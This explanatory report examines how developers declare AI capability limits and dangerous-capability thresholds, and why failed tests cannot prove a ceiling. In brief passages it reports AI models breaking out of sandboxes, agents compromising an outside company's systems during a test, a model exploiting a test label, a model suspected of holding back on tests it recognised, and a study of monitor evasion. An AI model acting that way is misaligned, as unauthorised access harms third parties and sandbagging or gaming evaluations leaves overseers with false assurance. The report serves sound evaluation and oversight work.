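# Using developers' declared capability limits in evaluating AI systems

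## What a declared capability limit is

A declared capability limit, or declared limit, is any published statement by a developer about the most its AI system can do. Such statements cover, for example, how much text a model accepts, what it scored on a standard exam, or whether it could help someone make a weapon. Evaluators inside and outside these companies routinely work from declared limits because nobody can test everything from scratch.

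### Three kinds of statement

Claude Fable 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a context window of one million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide compiled from developers' own pages. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. A figure like this is an operating rating, which is a range within which the developer says the system works.

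Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. This is a declared score, a benchmark result that the developer measured and published itself. It counts as a limit because readers tend to take it as the best the model will do on such questions.

A declared capability limit is a developer's statement that its AI system cannot do something or stays below a named capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross the automated AI R&D capability threshold". One reason it gave was that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

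Developers publish operating ratings on specification pages, near the prices. Anthropic's page for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the context window, the maximum output (128,000 tokens) and the training data cutoff date. Programmers use such figures to decide, for example, whether to give a model a whole archive or split it into pieces. Developers publish declared scores with launch announcements, such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and journalists and buyers' guides copy them. TecAdmin advises its readers to treat these scores "as claims rather than independent tests".

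Developers declare capability limits in the system card, the document they publish with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also declares them in separate risk reports. Readers of these documents include officials and outside reviewers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research, and worked partly from a supplement that Anthropic had not made public. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on capability tests. Firms that buy AI use the same sort of test to find out whether a system can take over a particular task, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025).

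### Two directions of error

A rating or score misleads when the system does less than the developer stated. MRCR v2 tests how well a model finds information buried in a long text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that, with one million tokens of input, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the test and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. A specification of "one million tokens" would be true of both models, since both accept that much text, but it would give a buyer very little information about how well either model uses it.

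A ceiling misleads when the system can do more than the developer stated. This error is harder to discover than a specification that promises too much, because a customer who gets less than promised will probably notice and complain, at least on tasks where wrong answers are easy to spot. A false ceiling draws no complaints and can stand until somebody gets the model to do what it supposedly could not do, which could cause harm with some abilities.

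Developers also make the opposite errors. They can measure a score too low, or set a ceiling too high out of caution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If some of those models could not have helped, their users were restricted unnecessarily.

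The same developer can have a reason to err in each of the two harmful directions, because large ratings and high scores both help sell models. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* advertises the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. Rankings also attract press coverage. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* led with Fable 5.2 overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard that both companies cite.

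A developer can save money by declaring a low ceiling, because crossing a threshold obliges it to add safeguards, and safeguards turn away customers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that automatic filters on Fable block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research tasks, and that an older model answers instead. Organisations that want the model without these filters have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic presented a fall of about 55% in blocked requests since Fable 5.1 as an improvement, which suggests that the blocks had been costing it business. Legal duties may add to these costs, since a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of these mostly voluntary frameworks into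 law.

Such reasons can have an effect even if nobody lies. A team that gets a disappointing benchmark score looks for a fault in its setup, but nobody does so after a low score on a weapons test, because that is the result everyone hoped for. Over many small decisions, that difference in effort would be enough to raise benchmark scores and lower declared capability limits.

Anthropic has also disclosed unfavourable information, which is evidence of candour. Its table shows Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on one benchmark, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

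Cybersecurity fits the pattern badly because the ability being sold is also the hazard. Anthropic advertises that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 software vulnerabilities in a test called CVE Rediscovery, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A higher figure makes the model more attractive to a firm that wants its code checked, but it should also be more worrying to anyone thinking about attackers. The commercial reason to report a high figure therefore conflicts with the cost reason to report a low one.

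### What a test measures

A test measures observed performance, which is what a system did on particular questions in a particular setup. Evaluators usually want to know about the underlying capability. A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Here, a system "tries" when the task itself best explains its output, meaning that the answer changes with the problem but not with its wording. This use of the word doesn't imply that the system has a mind.

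Under this definition, a model can fail at a task it is capable of doing. Fable 5, an earlier version, refused 9% of the questions when Artificial Analysis gave it Humanity's Last Exam, and a refusal is no evidence of whether the model could have answered. A correct answer is equally uninformative if the model remembered it from its training data.

"Reliably" matters as well, because an average score doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) works through an invented case with ten tasks and four attempts at each. Suppose a model solves six of the tasks every time and the other four never, so it averages 60%. Now suppose it solves nine of the tasks at least once but none of them on all four attempts. If it succeeds in 24 of the 40 attempts, it again averages 60%. A declared score of 60% would fit both cases, even though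 in the second the model can solve three more tasks and can't be trusted to solve any of them every time.

How far performance and capability can drift apart depends on the kind of error in the test. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero, so over enough questions it washes out. Most AI benchmarks quietly assume this model when they report a plain average. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it does not suit AI systems, and propose something closer to

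φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where s is the shift that comes from how the tester phrased the question, r the shift from technical settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and g the shift from context such as standing instructions. They leave room for further terms. None of these shifts need average zero in a given test. If the tester runs every question under one poor setting, the whole score drops, and a thousand more questions under that setting will only measure the wrong value more precisely.

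Evaluators have terms for several parts of this problem. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a system's best performance in a test, through prompts, tools, computation or further training. For CVE Rediscovery, for instance, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide what it could find. The *harness* is the software around the model: its tools, memory handling, prompts and stopping rules. Whatever tools Fable 5.2 had during Humanity's Last Exam were part of its harness, so its 74.2% score is a result for the model and the tools together.

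The *token budget* is the amount of text that a model may process and produce on one task before the test stops it. It differs from the context window, which is how much text the model can hold at one time; a model can work through many windows' worth of text on a long task. The budget changes what a score means. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publishing it, changing the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the original wording would have thought the model achieved its result within a fixed budget.

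A *proxy task* is a safe, scorable task that stands in for a dangerous or costly real one. In CVE Rediscovery, for example, finding published flaws stands in for finding unknown ones.

A *lower bound* is a level the system can at least reach, and an *upper bound* is a level it does not exceed. The 89.6% is a lower bound on what Mythos 5.2 can do with those 1,829 flaws, provided the model found them rather than recalled them. The statement that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold for automated research is an upper-bound claim. Tests establish lower bounds much more easily than upper bounds, because a model may fail only because it had too little time or the wrong tools.

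### What evaluators do with a declared limit

Evaluators use declared limits to choose the range of their tests, to compare systems and to bound risk, and a false limit causes different problems for each use.

Evaluators need to choose a range first because a test is informative only where the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A benchmark can't distinguish models when many score near the top or all of them fail. Published figures help evaluators estimate where the useful range is. If a figure is too high, an evaluator may set tasks at 900,000 tokens, see repeated failures, and blame the model's reasoning when the model had actually failed to keep track of the text.

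Setting a ceiling too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high. The evaluator leaves out the harder tasks as a waste of effort, so the results can't contradict the ceiling, and the next reader will mistake them for independent confirmation.

Comparisons between systems depend on whether the errors in their scores are equal. If every developer's scores ran five points high, the ranking would stay the same. But each developer picks its own setup, and even outside testers have to make choices that change the order. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers handled that model's refusals. Artificial Analysis let Claude Opus 4.8 answer where Fable 5 refused, and on that basis Fable 5 came first on the index with 64.9. Vals AI, another testing firm, did the same and got 75.14% on its overall index; counting the refusals as failures lowered that only to about 74%. On other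 tests, scoring refusals as failures or measuring the two models separately lowered Fable 5's standing significantly. "Fable 5" could reasonably mean either the model alone or the service a customer receives, and anyone ranking it has to choose between them.

The same mistake is easy to make when comparing numbers from different sources. Artificial Analysis recorded 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and Anthropic declares 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Some of that 21-point gap is presumably progress, but some may come from the tools or the change of tester, and we can't tell how much from the two figures alone.

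To bound risk, an evaluator assumes that the declared limit is correct and that the model therefore needs no safeguards against anything beyond it. Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk this way, using the threshold CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. When the company places a model at CB-1, it also decides which protections the model will have and which it will lack. If that placement is too low, the model will lack safeguards for an ability it has.

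People outside the company do contest where it places such limits. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) rejects Anthropic's account of how far Mythos 5.2 falls short on automated research, but he published his objection two days after the release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release, so a mistaken limit in a system card can come into use unchecked.

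## How a developer arrives at a declared ceiling

A declared ceiling is a developer's claim that a model cannot do some dangerous thing. Developers reach it in eight steps. They describe a way the model could cause severe harm, set the level of ability at which that harm becomes possible, and choose safe tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones. Then they get the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, score its performance, allow a margin for error, decide what the result means, and publish the decision. A mistake at any step can make the ceiling too low or too high.

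The best-documented cases come from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

### From a threat to a threshold

A threat scenario starts from expert knowledge of how attacks succeed and why they usually fail, and it should end in a short list of obstacles that a model might remove. For the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI reviewed cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding serious vulnerabilities, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System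 Card* (2026) lists laboratory skill as a main obstacle for a novice, especially the tacit knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed. For an expert who wants to create a new pathogen, OpenAI thinks the obstacles include coming up with the idea and designing the organism.

A developer that picks the wrong obstacle will measure the wrong ability, however careful the later steps are. Past incidents show what human attackers needed, but a model may not need the same things. For example, it could make up for clumsy work with thousands of attempts.

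A scenario can also leave out a route to harm. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, it objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, before it could fully automate that research. OpenAI's scenarios for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, include one in which the model breaks into a system without permission, with no malicious user involved. Other OpenAI models had already done this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

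The developer then turns the scenario into a threshold, a sentence it can judge a model against. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. A model reaches the lower High level if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations.

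Words like "many" and "hardened" leave room for argument. Two companies could test the same model, get identical results and still disagree about whether it was Critical.

Developers also revise their thresholds. CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, used to concern help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online record of companies' policy changes. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a moderately resourced team without replacing a world-class specialist. "Not CB-2" may therefore mean different things in system cards from before and after the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),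 from August, also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research.

A scale can't distinguish between models that have passed the threshold for its top level. OpenAI's top level is Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI gives that rating to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security work, although GPT-6 Cyber did better on most of the company's cybersecurity tasks.

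### Tasks that stand in for the dangerous one

A developer can't give novices a pathogen to test whether its model helps them grow it, so it writes proxy tasks and sets a cut-off score for each. OpenAI uses four such tests for the High level in biology and takes the cut-offs from human experts. For the virology questions, it used a study of 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The 78th percentile of their scores was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% for the cut-off.

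| Test for the High level | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests once OpenAI had allowed for refusals. The cut-offs are given to a decimal place, but they are not fixed. In February, OpenAI used a cut-off of 22.1% on its virology test when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex, so a model scoring 25% would have passed then but failed in September. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests Astra passed may be saturated, with most new models now scoring near the top, and it may retire them.

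Cut-offs for the Critical level are harder to set because there is no obvious group of people to measure. One of the four current tests uses SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 altered versions of the protein and must predict the rest. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60, where 1 is a perfect score, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting these measurements is not a threat in itself. It assumes that a model that does badly on this test would also do badly at designing something dangerous, and it calls this use of the test preliminary.

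Proxy tasks can give misleading results for reasons that have little to do with the cut-off. In an older test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some versions of Astra from partway through training worked this out from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true", and OpenAI has retired the test. On ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on known browser flaws, Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

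Contamination of this kind makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and so does a test that is easier than the real task. OpenAI's three cybersecurity tests of February 2026 matched the three skills in its threat scenario, and the company listed what each one left out. Capture-the-flag puzzles have scripted solutions. CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications. Cyber Range, a simulated network, has no defenders who might notice the intruder and less clutter than a real network. OpenAI therefore called excellence on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. The claim that excellence on all three is necessary is also an assumption, and it matters more for safety. If a model could do severe harm by a route that the tests omit, and it failed one of them, its declared ceiling would be too low.

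Written biology tests may overstate danger for a similar reason, since laboratory work takes more than knowing the right answer. In a trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. AI models were by then beating most experts on written virology questions, so the result is good evidence that high scores on written tests do not translate directly into success in the laboratory.

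It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only about four people in the AI group finished, against five in the comparison group. With so few finishers, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points against AI to six in its favour, and a six-point gain would nearly double the completion rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin, and the models dated from mid-2025. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies could overturn its decision to treat Astra as High.

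### Elicitation, score and safety margin

A test shows only what the testers manage to draw out of the model, so too little elicitation makes the declared ceiling too low. OpenAI's most thorough effort with Astra was a set of attacks on real, well-defended software. The model had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. Human experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

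For biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. It scored 0.35 on SHP2, slightly below the standard model, so refusals probably weren't what limited Astra's score. A better prompt or better tools might still have raised it. OpenAI describes all these results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability.

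The rules for scoring a test can change the verdict. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's 63.3% corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60. Counting refusals as correct brings the total to 54, which means Astra refused 16 questions and got six wrong. That rule moves Astra from well below the cut-off to well above it. The rule is generous, but Astra would probably have passed if it had answered every question. It got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86%, and the same rate on the other 16 would have kept it above 80%. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the virology questions, leaves refusals out of its scoring. It gave a pre-release version of Astra 57.8% on its virology test, which falls between OpenAI's two figures.

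Testers also choose whether to measure a model's best attempt or its usual one. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, while OpenAI averages over three attempts on CVE-Bench because it wants to measure consistency there. Faulty marking can also distort scores. OpenAI found that the public marking software for SEC-bench Pro, another test of finding flaws in browsers, could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited the score any model could get. OpenAI therefore added a second AI system to check the work.

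A developer that has only lower bounds needs a safety margin before it can declare a ceiling. Let *s* be the score, *t* the cut-off, and *d* the most that better elicitation could plausibly add. The test supports a ceiling only if

s + d < t

In one of OpenAI's Critical-level tests, the model has to predict how well variants of a harmless virus shell will package genetic material. Astra scored 0.528 and the cut-off is 0.600, so the test supports the ceiling only if *d* is below 0.072. OpenAI publishes *s* and *t* for this test but no estimate of *d*. The margin is wider on a test about which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, where the helpful-only version scored 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75. But the wider margin helps only if 0.75 is roughly the score at which danger begins, and that cut-off is based on the same survey of 14 people.

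Developers can build in a margin by setting a threshold below the dangerous level of capability. OpenAI calls its February cybersecurity cut-offs "canary thresholds." A model that exceeds them has not shown the dangerous ability, but OpenAI stops assuming that the model lacks it. This reduces the risk of declaring a ceiling that is too low, but makes unnecessary safeguards more likely.

### Judgement and publication

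People then decide what the scores mean. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders make the decision. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a longer process at Anthropic, in which one team tests the model, another criticises the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives them, and the chief executive decides. All these people work for the company that wants to release the model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff when its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a high level of ability in automated research.

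In its September 2026 findings, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 abilities. This judgment depends heavily on comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It says those weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

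This is sensible, because a company learns a lot about a model in use and should draw on that knowledge. But the new ceiling can be no more certain than the old one, and Anthropic had put Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". It made the same kind of argument for Claude Opus 5 in July, when it found that model's research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5. If each model in a series is only slightly better than the one before, the series can cross a threshold without any single comparison showing it. For automated research, Anthropic partly guards against this by also checking an absolute measure, which is whether AI has doubled the pace of its own development for a sustained period. It found no such doubling with Opus 5.5.

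The company also gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had built for Fable 5. An error in the CB-2 finding would therefore do less harm than if the model had been released with no biological safeguards.

Publication can introduce errors. System cards omit information, sometimes for good reason. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards because the full version contains details useful to attackers. A summary can also state a conclusion more firmly than the analysis does. In its detailed discussion of biology, OpenAI says that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that later studies might change this. In the summary at the start of the same chapter, it says that Astra "reaches" the High level, so someone who reads only the summary will mistake the precautionary rating for a finding.

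### "Does not reach", "cannot rule out" and "treated as High"

These phrases are claims about different things, though they sound like points on one scale. "Does not reach" is about the model, and only it declares a ceiling. Anyone who gets the model to show the missing ability proves this claim false. "Cannot rule out" is about what the developer knows, so later tests can replace it but can hardly refute it. "Treated as High" is about what the developer does, and would be false only if the matching safeguards were missing. OpenAI went through all of these wordings in its cybersecurity findings in less than a year.

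| Model | Threshold | OpenAI's wording | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | Does not reach | Too inconsistent in operations |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | High | Cannot rule out; treated as High | Passed all three canary thresholds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical | Does not reach | Found flaws and parts of attacks, but could not complete attacks unaided |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Critical | Cannot rule out | Early test results and expert opinion |
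| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Critical | Meets | Working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system |

The change in February followed a fairly small change in the published scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, its measure of consistency. It ran 34 CVE-Bench problems three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The precautionary wording suits a result this close to the cut-off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, announcing GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits ‘high’ for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026) while the company was saying that it had no definitive evidence of this.

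OpenAI had begun to act on a finding of "cannot rule out" by the time its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on 7 August. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The firmer finding came 25 days later, and if OpenAI had waited for it, the controls on Astra would have been weaker during those weeks.

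A claim of "meets" also needs evidence, and the evidence for Astra was strong but not uniform. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Whether that amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the stricter classification. If OpenAI was wrong, legitimate security researchers face needless extra checks and blocked work.

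The newest cards contain fewer ceilings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology. OpenAI's summary no longer uses the word "treated" for biology. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach".

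Anthropic, by contrast, still places Mythos 5.2 below its own threshold for automated research. Yet Mowshowitz reports that Epoch, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found GPT-6.2 Astra about equal to Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2. The two companies have therefore made opposite declarations about AI research for models of similar general ability. The models may differ in research ability, but much of the difference in the declarations probably comes from the thresholds. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace its researchers or double its pace of development, while OpenAI's tests for High include tasks such as finding bugs in failed experiments and shortening a small training run. Evaluators should compare "below the threshold" declarations across companies only alongside the thresholds themselves.

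### What outsiders found in the evidence

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' test reports mostly did not support their claims. His main complaint was that a company would publish strong results in biology or cybersecurity and then conclude that the model was safe, without saying what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI partly addressed this by giving cut-offs in the Astra card. On SHP2, a score of 0.60 would have counted against the ceiling, and Astra got 0.40. OpenAI still gives no rule for combining the tests, such as how many of the four a model has to pass before the company treats it as High.

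STREAM, a reporting standard researchers proposed the same year, lists what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the decision. Comparing a card with such a list shows whether outsiders have enough information to check a ceiling, but not whether the ceiling is right. A developer could report a badly chosen test in full, or publish almost nothing and still be right about its model.

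METR went further in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low, but it did not think Anthropic had shown this. Much of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was not very informative, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such questions are badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one when it summarised the results, an error that made the model look less capable and that can matter in a small survey.

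METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. This later evidence is relevant to whether the ceiling was true, but it could not have justified the decision to release the model, because nobody had it at the time.

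Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR expected the public version to change and wrote a second review of the version it anticipated, but advised people to read its first review. Anthropic has since used outside testers before a release, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as testers. In the system card, Anthropic says external testing agreed with its finding on automated research.

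Outside tests do not always agree with the developer's. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. However, two outside experts found the model weak at coming up with threats. If Sequitur is right, OpenAI's tests understate what the model can do.

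Developers decide how much outsiders see and for how long. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether the first GPT-6 Astra could evade monitoring, and reported that limited time made its analysis less thorough. It could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. In some long cybersecurity runs, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. METR notes that it accepts confidentiality terms when it works with companies, and that the companies can withdraw. Published reviews therefore cover only companies that let the review go ahead, and may miss the least favourable evidence.

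### What the law requires

In the European Union, Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act require the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The duties apply to declared scores more than to ceilings. A firm selling software that ranks job applicants will have to state how accurate the software is, but the articles do not require the firm to state whether the model inside could help to make a weapon.

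Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise state-of-the-art elicitation, with enough effort to match what a realistic attacker could manage. This is meant to prevent ceilings that are too low. Signatories have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, and need not bring in independent evaluators for it. This saves work on minor updates, but it depends on the kind of comparison that Anthropic made between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. A mistake about the earlier model could therefore carry over to the later one without any outsider checking the original assessment or the comparison.

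California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knew of a dangerous ability and denied it would break this law. One that declared too low a ceiling because its testers stopped early would probably be exempt if stopping then was reasonable. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which could involve outsiders before anyone has reason to suspect a false statement.

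## Why failed tests do not prove a ceiling

A model that fails to break into a test network may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, too little time or bad luck. Its failure shows only that it did not do the task under those conditions, whereas a single success would show that it can. Developers base declared ceilings largely on failures, so the errors discussed here mostly make those ceilings too low.

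Successes need checking too, but testers can settle many doubts by reproducing the result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) quantifies the difference between successes and failures as evidence. If a test procedure produces a false success one time in a hundred, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. A failure barely changes those odds if even a capable model would rarely succeed.

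A little notation helps to explain the asymmetry. Let p(h, T) be the model's success rate on task T with setup h, which includes the prompts, tools and time. A tester measures p(h₀, T) for one chosen setup, h₀. A ceiling is a claim about the best setup that anyone might use, and

p(h₀, T) ≤ max over h of p(h, T)

The right side must be high if the left side is high, but it can still be anything up to 1 if the left side is low.

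Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's best performance. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting might turn a failure into a success. They think more thorough testing cannot remove this limit as long as evaluators infer ability from behaviour.

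Other assessments are similar but slightly less absolute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do certain dangerous tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks, and warns that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate those risks. Whether a ceiling is impossible or only difficult to prove depends on which errors a tester can measure, and testers can measure errors due to chance.

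### No successes in 20 attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p each time it attempts a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high success rate would make a long run of failures surprising, so the tester can rule out any rate at which such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

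p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 26% after 10 failed attempts, 14% after 20 and 1% after 299. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the limit at 3/n. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives 99% confidence and raises the limit after 20 failures from 14% to 21%.

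Suppose a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time. A developer who tests it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), and could honestly report that every attempt failed. But a user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

The report should also change an evaluator's mind very little. If the evaluator had thought success rates of 2% and zero equally likely, the 20 failures would lower the probability of the 2% rate only from 50% to 40%.

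For the 95% limit to leave a user at most a 5% chance of any success, a tester needs about 58.4 failures for every attempt the user will make. If the user will make 100 attempts, the tester needs about 5,840 failures in a row. Attackers can automate their attempts, so a ceiling based on 20 failures is very weak if one success would do serious harm.

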